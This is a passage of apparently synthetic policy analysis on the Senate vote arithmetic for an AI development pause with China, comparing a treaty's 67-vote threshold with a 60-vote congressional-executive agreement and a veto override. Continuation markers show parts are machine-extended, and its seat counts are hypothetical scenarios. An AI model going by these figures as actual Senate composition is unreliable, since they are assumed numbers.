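In 2026 a treaty backed by Trump was the most favorable route to 67 votes, but he showed little sign of pursuing one. A serious accident, or evidence that China was about to overtake the United States, might change his mind. Even then, Republicans might not follow him as closely as they followed Nixon or Reagan. A treaty he signed late in his term could also lose Republican votes under a Democratic successor, as George H. W. Bush's Chemical Weapons Convention did.

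### Sixty votes instead of 67

If supporters submitted the pause as a congressional-executive agreement, they would need at most 60 votes in the Senate, the number required for cloture. With all 56 Democrats in favor, they would need four Republicans instead of 11, or 9 percent of the Republicans in the Senate.

Six of the 15 totals in the table above reach 67, but ten reach the lower threshold of 60. With 56 united Democrats, the Disabilities Convention rate would be enough for a law, and the test ban rate would fall one vote short. In a 50–50 Senate, the New START rate would produce 65 votes, enough for a law but two short of a treaty. With ten of the 56 Democrats opposed, the New START rate would produce exactly 60, and only because 13.6 Republicans rounds up to 14.

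Democrats will also control the House from January 2027, which removes the obstacle that would probably have stopped the Disabilities Convention if it had been proposed as a law instead of a treaty. But supporters would have almost no Senate votes to spare in several of these cases.

The legislative route also depends on the president. If Trump vetoed a bill that imposed a pause, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. That is the same Senate threshold as for a treaty, plus a second one in the House. Even if Congress overrode the veto, the law would bind only Americans until a president was willing to negotiate a pause with China.
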